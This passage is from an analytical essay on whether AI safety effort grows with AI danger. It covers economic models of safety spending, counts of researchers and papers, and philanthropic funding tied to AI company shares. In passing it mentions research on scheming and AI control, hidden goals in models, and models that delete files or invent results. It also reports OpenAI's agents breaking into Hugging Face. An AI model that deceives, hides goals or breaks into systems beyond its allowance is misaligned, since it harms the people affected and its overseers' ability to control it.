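| | Fixed safety share | Planner, γ at most 1 | Planner, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero |
| ε moderately above β | Hazard grows without limit | Hazard settles above zero, so catastrophe comes eventually | Hazard eventually falls to zero, so humanity may survive |
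| ε far above β | Hazard grows without limit | Catastrophe comes eventually | Catastrophe comes eventually |

"Moderately" here means that (ε − β)/β is smaller than *r*, the long-run growth in output per person that research delivers for each 1 percent of population growth. Humanity has a chance only if this condition holds. A growing population enlarges the economy, which raises the hazard, but it also supplies more safety researchers, who lower it. If research is too hard, the first effect outweighs the second even when nearly everybody works on safety. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of *r* between 0.5 and 2. His illustrative values give (ε − β)/β = 0.33, which meets the condition. With ε = 0.75 and β just below 0.5, the ratio is above 0.5, so the condition fails if *r* is at the low end.

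He calls this doomed case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside, partly because nobody could change its outcome. That makes sense for someone deciding what to work on, but a forecaster has to include it when averaging over possible outcomes.

The model's slow pace is a bigger problem for applying it to AI. The simulation starts 600 years ago and runs for another thousand. A reader in the discussion thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the graphs cover hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100. If incomes grow 2 percent a year, a year of life worth four years of consumption today will be worth 4.6 in a decade. Rising wealth would thus raise what people will pay for safety by about a sixth, while AI could change beyond recognition in the same decade. A fast response would have to come from the other part of the planner's rule, the danger itself,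 which works only if people can see it. Even then, the simulated planner moves ordinary workers into safety first and scientists only much later, whereas AI safety needs the scientists first.

### Putting technology in place of consumption

A summary of *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports another objection to Aschenbrenner's model. In the model, danger comes from consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from advancing technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect the danger to shrink.

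Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model and believe that the new version escapes this criticism. Its hazard function, with the two exponents renamed here to avoid confusion, is

δ = δ̄ · A^a · x^b.

*A* is the level of technology, measured as the most that people could consume, and it grows at a steady rate regardless of what anyone does. The planner chooses *x*, the fraction of this maximum that people consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by forgoing risky products and processes. Each 1 percent improvement in technology directly raises the hazard by *a* percent. Cutting *x* by 1 percent lowers the hazard by about *b* percent.

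The crucial assumption is that *b* is larger than *a*. This means that when technology improves, people can keep their old standard of living, put the entire gain into safety, and face a lower hazard than before. Otherwise, they could avert catastrophe only by shrinking consumption towards nothing. It is unclear whether AI satisfies this condition, which requires that money can buy enough safety to offset each advance. Unsolved problems in alignment could prevent that for a while, regardless of spending.

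Given that assumption, the planner does best to sacrifice no consumption at first, because people are still fairly poor and the hazard is small. The hazard rises during this period. After a certain date, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, whereas if γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe eventually happens.

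Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation that uses γ = 1.5, *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and 2 percent annual growth. It can be read as starting in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rises 2 percent a year, is 0.1 percent today and peaks in about 25 years. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, compared with 35 years to double on the way up. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent.

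Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the long wait before any spending is a weakness of the simple version, and they show that a small change to the hazard function removes it. The wait also poses a problem for forecasters, because if a rational response can start at zero and then grow quickly, low spending today is no evidence against a large response later. For the same reason, nothing observed so far about safety spending supports the model.

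The paper also separates two sources of danger. *State risk* comes from living with a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, and builds up every year. *Transition risk* comes from developing something new. Faster progress can reduce total state risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. It doesn't reduce a transition risk that people must take once at any speed, although good policy can still make each step safer. Training a more capable AI system than any before it looks largely like a transition, so this part of the case for speed applies only partly to AI.

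In the December 2025 version of their paper, which later papers cite as 2026, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any risky technology already exists, halting technological growth is not safe, and the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. Growing more slowly than that would reduce both consumption and safety. In the earlier version, they named the main exceptions as sufficiently extreme policy failures and acceleration that adds to the risk directly. Competition between AI companies could lead to both.

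### What a planner would pay and what people do pay

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what fraction of consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe and guarantee a safe future in which AI makes everyone rich. Their model starts when AI takes over the important decisions in the economy and government, which by their definition can happen whether the AI's goals are good or bad.

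In the low-risk case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everybody immediately and, if it doesn't, a further 1 percent chance of doing so after 50 years. With γ = 1, the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year to remove these risks. If the planner discounts the future at 3 percent and AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, the payment is 25 percent. For a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the payment is 87.5 percent.

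These are meant to be lower bounds, since a planner with γ above 1 would pay nearly everything or refuse to build the AI at all. With γ = 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, the planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below about 0.28 percent. Growiec and Prettner point out that heads of leading AI companies have publicly put the risk at 10 to 25 percent and are still building AI.

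The 10 percent figure is the price of removing the whole risk. It doesn't measure how much risk a given amount of money would remove, and a planner who found that alignment research achieved nothing would spend nothing on it, however great the risk. The payment also starts at the takeover and comes out of an economy that may be growing explosively, so it isn't directly comparable with today's budgets.

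These figures also depend on how far consumption today exceeds the level at which life is only just worth living. The published results imply that it is about 47,000 times that level. If it is instead 50 times that level, the same formulas give a minimum payment of about 5 percent, and the 25 percent figure falls to 18 percent.

None of these corrections closes the gap. Growiec and Prettner describe actual spending on AI safety and alignment research as close to zero percent of world consumption. That may undercount the effort, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that figures for explicit spending leave out what people give up because of regulation and the precautions they take mainly against smaller disasters. But these omissions would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

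People might also be spending little because they think the risk is extremely small. Under Growiec and Prettner's assumptions of 3 percent discounting and 30 percent growth, a planner who would pay only a thousandth of consumption to remove an immediate risk of extinction must put that risk at about 1 in 20,000. Even the superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament was many times higher.

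A better explanation is that the planner, who counts everybody's losses and decides for everybody, does not exist. Real decision-makers bear only a small part of the harm, as Shah's questioner pointed out. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh, in a talk on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), likewise expects both markets and governments to spend too little on preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI. These people may be unusually willing to take risks and may feel that their rivals leave them no choice.

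A planner's choice is therefore a poor forecast of how much people will spend, but it could still be a reasonable forecast of whether spending will rise or fall. If real spending were always the same small fraction of the ideal, the two would grow at the same rate. Rising health budgets show that people respond to wealth roughly as the theory predicts, and at least some of this should carry over to AI because, as Shah said, developers want to live too. But nothing in the models keeps the fraction constant. Competition between developers could intensify as AI becomes more valuable, and the fraction would then shrink just when the ideal was rising fastest.

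The size of the shortfall also matters. If the world had a thousandth of the planner's safety goods, the hazard would be about eight times as high under Aschenbrenner's formula with β = 0.3, even if both quantities then grew at the same rate.

The wealth that AI creates may also come too late to pay for making it safe. Growiec and Prettner assume that growth stays near its historical 1.75 percent a year until AI takes over the decisions, because slow human judgement holds the economy back. In their model, the great increase in wealth comes only after that, when people can no longer correct a misaligned system.

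### Safety spending inside one company

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the AI company of the 18-month takeoff scenario instead of the world economy. The company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. A regulator then moves some of that computing power into safety to minimize the chance of catastrophe. It must do so without reducing service to customers beyond a set limit or delaying any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

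The results again come from a calibrated scenario built on judgements by the AI Futures Project and are not estimates of real probabilities. Gan also had to assume how quickly the returns to safety research diminish. In the model, half of the company's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, since staff learn from watching deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

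In the main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff. This allows a constant safety share of nearly 15 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The regulator can lower it further, for the same loss to customers, by varying the safety share over time. The best schedule Gan found puts more than a third of computing power into safety at the start, then lowers the share in steps until it is back at 5 percent halfway through the climb in capability. This reduces the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent. When Gan starts from a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, a schedule of this kind lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the schedule removes about half of the total hazard.

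Larger sacrifices reduce the risk further, with diminishing returns:

| Limit on lost customer service | Risk with a constant safety share | Risk with more safety early, at customers' expense | Risk if the regulator may also slow capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None lost (full speed) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 58% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 41% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 31% | 30% | 21% |

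The last column also varies the timing, and assumes that customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level, but it also delays the better service customers will eventually get. The delay is worthwhile only when the sacrifice is large, because customers then have so little computing power left that losing more would hurt them more than waiting.

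In the growth models, safety takes a rising share of resources as society gets richer. Gan's schedule runs in the opposite direction, and Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions.

In Gan's model, the regulator gives a unit of customer service the same weight whenever customers receive it, so extra service does not lose value as the takeoff proceeds. In the growth models, by contrast, people who are already rich care less about extra consumption, so they lose little when resources move into safety later. A month of safety work in Gan's model takes the least service away from customers at the beginning, when the company has few chips and weak models.

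Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends, on the grounds that a very capable AI that is still under control could help to align its successors. Knowledge from the first month reduces the hazard in every later month, while knowledge from the last month has almost no remaining danger to reduce. If the danger continues after the takeoff, early work keeps its advantage over late work, but the outcome is far worse. In one such case, a constant safety share that costs customers the same 11.5 percent leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

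Finally, the model assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the amount. Researchers learn no more per month from five percent of the company's chips at the end of the takeoff than at the start, although that share then provides eight times as much computing power. By contrast, each percentage point of chips used for customers provides more service as computing power grows. The assumption about safety learning is the most questionable of the three, since researchers presumably learn something from larger experiments that they don't learn from smaller ones. If the part of learning that needs dedicated computing power grows with the square root of the amount, growth in computing power no longer favours early safety work, though the other two reasons still do.

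A forecaster who expects effort to grow with the danger is therefore expecting a pattern that, in this scenario, wastes much of the effort's value. The scenario also gives no reason to expect the better pattern. Gan's company has no aims of its own, and the regulator can see and control how it uses its computing power. Without the regulator, the company would stay at 5 percent.

Gan's advice could be reversed if AI made safety research much more productive. The baseline assumes that stronger models speed up capability research tenfold over the takeoff but do not speed up safety research. For late safety work to become the better investment, its productivity would have to more than triple over the same period, and even that might not be enough. Whether AI systems can speed up alignment research by that much therefore affects when the work should be done as well as how much of it there will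 be.

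## How people and money in AI safety have grown

Forecasters who assume that safety effort will grow with the danger can compare that assumption with the growth so far. Safety effort has grown since 2010, but to contain a rising danger, it should also speed up when AI becomes visibly more capable and at least keep pace with capability research. Whether it has done either depends on whether it is measured by headcount, publications or donations.

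### The people

Stephen McAleese has twice counted the people working in AI safety, in *full-time equivalents* (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he gives totals of about 400 for 2022 and about 1,100 for 2025. Technical researchers, who work on alignment, interpretability, testing and similar problems, increased from about 300 to 600, and everyone else, mostly in policy, governance and advocacy, from about 100 to 500.

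These totals imply growth of 40 percent a year, but the 2025 list includes organisations missing from the 2022 list, so some of the apparent growth comes from more complete counting. To estimate a trend, McAleese listed every organisation he could find with its founding year, and guessed its present number of FTEs from its staff page, LinkedIn and published research. He added up the organisations that existed in each year since 2010 and fitted curves to the totals. Technical organisations grew in number by 24 percent a year and technical FTEs by 21 percent, which is the middle rate in the invented example. The non-technical side grew about 30 percent a year.

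This method's main flaw is that it counts every organisation at its 2025 size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, enters the count that year with 30 safety researchers. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. The model estimates that about 50 people were researching existential risk from AI in 2015, but a reader who knew the field then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too many. Growth from 50 to 600 in ten years is 28 percent a year, while growth from 30 to 600 is 35 percent. McAleese's 2022 model, in which each organisation starts with one person and grows steadily, also gave 28 percent.

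The flaw also hides any response by existing organisations. If they had all doubled their safety teams after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the curve would show the extra people as already there before the release. Founding dates don't have this problem. McAleese's list has 11 technical groups founded in the five years from 2016 to 2020, then 9 in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. So people began founding safety groups much faster in 2021, well before ChatGPT, and its release did not obviously change the pace. However, one of the 2023 groups was the British government's AI Security Institute, which by 2025 had about 50 technical FTEs, more than any other organisation on the list.

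One commenter compared McAleese's rates with the growth of capability research. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and the number of machine learning papers was doubling roughly every two years. The commenter concluded that capability research was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If safety research grows by only 21 percent, its share of researchers will halve in five to ten years. If it grows by 28 to 35 percent, as the corrected figures for 2015 suggest, its share will stay roughly steady. The headcount is too rough to tell which rate is right, but neither rate suggests that the safety share is rising.

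McAleese's total is probably too low. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many university researchers and most Chinese institutes. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. There is also some overcounting. A staff member at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 non-technical FTEs thought only about a quarter of the institute's work was relevant. Undercounting by the same factor every year would not change the growth rate, but McAleese suspects that academic work has grown faster than the organisations he counted.

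The field is tiny by any of these figures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026. That is an average of about 100,000 a year, though advertisements don't show how many people hold these jobs. But the supply of newcomers to safety is growing quickly. By one unpublished estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of everyone working in the field in 2025. It isn't clear how many of them will find jobs in the field.

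### The papers

The jump is clearer in publications. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
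| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share grew 45 percent in 2022, 59 percent in 2023, and 172 percent in 2024, then 46 and 37 percent in the next two years. Researchers submitted the 2024 papers roughly a year after ChatGPT came out, so the surge looks like a response to a visible jump in capability. But growth then returned to about its earlier rate. Fear also may not have caused the surge, because ChatGPT and its successors gave researchers something new to study. A paper on tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules counts as safety research whether or not its authors worry about catastrophe.

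A much wider survey found no comparable rise in the safety share. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers articles with English titles and abstracts and defines safety very broadly. Safety articles increased by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, or about 33 percent a year, with an especially big jump in 2023. They still made up only about 2 percent of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. This is close to the conference figure for 2023, and the survey stops before the years in which the conference share rose most, so the two sources may not conflict.

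The growth at the conferences comes mostly from people outside the specialist field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, the figure was 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text could be checked, or about 16 percent. This supports Shah's expectation that ordinary AI researchers will take up safety problems as they appear.

The growth in safety papers is weaker evidence that alignment effort grows with the danger when we look at what the papers study. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Another 584 are about attacking models or making them robust to attack. Only 34 deal with scheming and deception, and nine with *control*, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Conferences are a poor guide to these last two subjects,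 since specialists publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts. Still, the rise in the safety share from 1 to 8 percent does not show that research on AI systems that deceive their developers has grown in proportion.

China accounts for a smaller share of AI safety research than of AI research overall. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts its share of all AI publications at nearly 36 percent by 2025. By ETO's count, 12 percent of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had authors at Chinese institutions, compared with 30 percent for American ones. The gap between China's two shares is probably narrower than these figures suggest, because they cover different years and ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

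Chinese output is growing, however. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, which tracks AI safety in China, counted 57 papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, though two months are weak evidence for a trend. Of the 28 key research groups Concordia identified, 20 are at universities. There is little philanthropy for independent researchers, and foreign charities can pay for work in China only by registering an office or going through a Chinese partner. The donations that now drive the field in the United States and Britain therefore cannot explain the growth in China, and they will not easily reach researchers there.

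### The money

Donations have grown much faster than headcounts. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

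The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give such money, lists the other donors:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
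| Smaller funds | about $30 million | about $50 million |
| **Sum** | **about $550 million** | **about $1.8 billion** |

Many of these figures are best guesses. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview is twice the amount it moved in the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice because one fund gives through another, and the Bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the one Coefficient Giving reports for its technical and field-building work. Part of the total goes to work other than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, puts biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people in the same programme as the safety of AI models. But no plausible correction would eliminate a threefold increase in one year.

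Governments and industry funds give far less. Britain's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs it, later raised the total to £27 million and announced the first 60 grants. The project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon as well as public bodies. Coefficient Giving committed roughly ten times as much in one month. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own association, runs a fund that gave just over $5 million to 11 projects in one round (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Governments also employ researchers directly, but their safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff, according to Coefficient Giving's head, Alexander Berger, in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

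In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit about a month old, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is nearly as much as the $168 million Coefficient had committed two years earlier to all its technical safety, security and field-building work. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, which plans to use AI to speed up rigorous theoretical and experimental alignment research. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) notes that the grant is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit.

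Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to others, and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results.

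These terms show that money can be committed well before the research it funds is done. Coefficient Giving's other large grants of 2026 include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on control and deceptive models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Much of the $1 billion will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later. As a result, research will increase less in 2026 than commitments do, and work will continue for a while if new commitments stop.

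It is harder to add people than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for top talent. Both may be sensible, but when donations triple in a year and the number of researchers grows by a third at most, much of the money has to go toward spending more per researcher. The forecaster's *e* should therefore grow faster than the number of researchers but more slowly than donations.

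### What set off the increase

The timing does not fit a prompt response to danger. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT, and rose most steeply in 2026. Part of the delay was administrative. A critic complained that the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, had given surprisingly little to technical safety in the previous few years. Favaloro, who made grants in that area, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back too much for a year or two, and that it had struggled to hire technical ones. His team also looked for opportunities it had missed, but found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

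So even Coefficient Giving, a very rich donor that had worried about AI for a decade, could not raise its effort quickly when the danger became obvious. It has since improved its procedures. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. The next increase could come faster than the last one if Coefficient Giving can find people to fund.

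Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the increase. One is that powerful AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected, potentially within a few years. The other is that many new donations may be coming, and organisations need time to grow before they can use the money well. It is hard to separate the response to danger in the first reason from the effect of AI wealth in the second, partly because the evidence for fast progress includes the unprecedented growth in AI companies' revenue, which is also the source of the new wealth.

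Comparing a donor's AI safety giving with its giving to unrelated causes helps separate the effect of wealth from that of danger. If only wealth mattered, giving to all causes should grow at a similar rate. Berger's (2026) *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by just over 50 percent in 2025. Its AI safety commitments rose by 109 percent, which suggests that greater danger, or at least a changed view of AI, contributed to the growth.

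*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes how a $175 million commitment to GiveWell, which funds health programmes in poor countries, grew to $1 billion in July 2026. Coefficient Giving also halved the amount of good a grant must do per dollar to be funded, as one would expect of a donor with more money coming. Cuts to American foreign aid had increased the need for global health funding, so wealth doesn't explain all of this. But alarm about AI can't explain a nearly sixfold increase in a commitment to global health.

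Giving by donors without AI fortunes is another way to check whether effort responds to danger. In July 2026 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a traditional foundation, announced that it aims to give $100 million by 2031 to make AI, biotechnology and quantum computing safer, having made only $10 million in exploratory grants before that (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). This looks like a real response to danger, and so does the British institute. Both are small, though, and Hewlett's planned $20 million a year across three technologies is about 1 percent of what the Bulletin's donors expect to give for AI safety alone. The conference papers are probably the best evidence of a broad response, since five out of six have no visible link to the safety donors.

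If AI wealth reliably led to safety spending, it would not matter much to a forecaster where the money comes from. AI wealth has raised safety spending much faster than ordinary growth does in the economists' models, because it went to a small number of people, many of whom were already worried about AI. This funding can also grow even if the public never notices the danger, because the wealth behind it grows with AI's commercial success. But it depends on the owners giving their wealth away, on their giving it to safety work, and on the wealth keeping its value.

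### Donations that depend on share prices

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away about $37 billion annually. If a twentieth of that annual giving went to AI safety, it would roughly match everything the Bulletin's donors expect to give in 2026.

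Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. *"Voluntary, revocable"* (Canelakes, 2026) examines the charitable promises attached to those shares. Anthropic put 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund, employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, and the company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. Together these were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, the price early on the first day of trading. Two trading days later the shares closed at $87.64, which reduced the total to $144 billion. At the offer price of $83, it would be $136 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of the promised donations by about $1.6 billion.

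Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing calls these pledges voluntary and revocable. The founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Employees can also place their gifts in accounts that have no deadline for passing the money on. Much of the wealth may therefore arrive after the few years in which Coefficient Giving and Resolution think the most dangerous systems could appear.

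The donors also don't have to spend the money on alignment. Anthropic's recent commitments include $200 million for work on AI's effects on the labour market and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career people in nonprofits. Pollard mentions global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare among the causes whose supporters are preparing for the windfall. A forecaster who counted the whole $37 billion a year as safety effort would greatly overestimate that effort, and nobody has a good estimate of the right fraction.

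Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. At the time, Redwood was funded largely by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The more such groups rely on donors who own AI shares, the more their budgets depend on the companies they examine.

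How bad this is depends on why share prices fall. If they fall because progress has stalled, the danger is also growing more slowly, and a smaller safety budget does less harm. Funding then rises and falls with capability, as a forecaster would want. But prices could also fall because an AI system has caused a disaster and governments and courts are acting against its maker. A price war could wipe out companies' profits while pushing them to release models faster. Or a company could hold back a dangerous model and lose revenue to a less careful rival, in which case donors would lose money because the company behaved well. In these last three cases, safety funding shrinks just when the work becomes more urgent.

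AI safety lost a major source of money in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Bankman-Fried, a billionaire, had been among the most important backers of effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety funding comes. ChatGPT appeared the same month and made it much easier to argue for spending on AI safety. According to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), the movement is still dealing with the consequences of the collapse.

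Once the restrictions on selling end, donors can protect themselves by selling early and spreading their investments. Multi-year grants and a wider set of donors also help. According to Stanford PACS, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. But many of the new donors expected in 2027 hold the same few shares, so adding donors will not by itself make the funding safer. An estimate with response should give this funding a wide range, correlated with how AI development goes, and not extend 2026's growth in a straight line.

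### Researchers and computing power inside the companies

Even if the share-price link holds, safety effort would have to grow quickly to keep up with capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Coefficient Giving's safety commitments grew about 2.4 times a year from 2024 to 2026, and technical headcount by perhaps a third at most. Computing power is not the same as danger, but only the money has grown at a comparable rate, and it has done so for two years.

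The largest gap in these figures is the safety work done inside the AI companies. McAleese's 2025 list has 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the numbers were so small. McAleese explained that he had counted only teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and that many other employees may spend part of their time on it. The donation totals leave out what the companies spend on salaries and computing power for their own safety research, and none of the headcounts includes the work AI systems now do. Resolution, which has the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made, hopes only to bring rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the leading companies.

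## How much effort AI companies give to safety as their models improve

Outside donors can pay researchers, but the AI companies control most of the computing power and the newest models. A forecast that relies on growing safety effort is therefore largely a forecast of how a few companies will divide their resources. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in a personal essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, that misalignment will either grow or shrink as AI systems help build their successors, because it is unlikely to stay exactly level. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and thinks this depends more on execution and investment than on new discoveries.

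### Reasons to spend and reasons not to

An AI company loses customers if its model deletes their files or invents results, so it will pay to fix such faults even if it never thinks about catastrophe. Its owners and staff would also die in an extinction, as Shah pointed out. A reputation for safety helps it hire, too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how this hiring advantage can spread good practice, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

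In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves of this mechanism but doubts that its benefits outweigh its harms. He objects that the standard Anthropic sets is still "woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a company does more to raise other companies' safety standards when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

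All these incentives work best on faults that customers or job candidates can see. Barak describes the problem in ordinary software, where developers gain much more directly from new features than from security. A security hole doesn't harm the developer until somebody exploits it, and even then the harm often falls on other people. Similarly, a hidden goal in an AI system doesn't reduce sales until it affects the model's behavior, and most of the resulting harm would fall on people outside the company.

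One company's safety research also benefits its rivals. Amodei wants rivals to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, which makes everyone safer but gives Anthropic no advantage for having funded the research. A company that counts only its own gains will therefore spend too little on safety research.

Slowing down is even harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the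 tools for slowing down together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October stock-market filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to build better ones.

Even a company that takes the danger seriously can persuade itself to keep building AI. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if the careful company builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. The careful company would then make humanity less safe by stopping alone. The arithmetic is right, but every company can apply it to itself. If each company believes it is the careful one, they all continue, even though most of them are wrong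 about being the careful one.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. This was the clearest promise any AI company had made about safety effort. OpenAI gave the work to a new Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and set a deadline of four years.

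The team lasted ten months. It published research, including a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and launched a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

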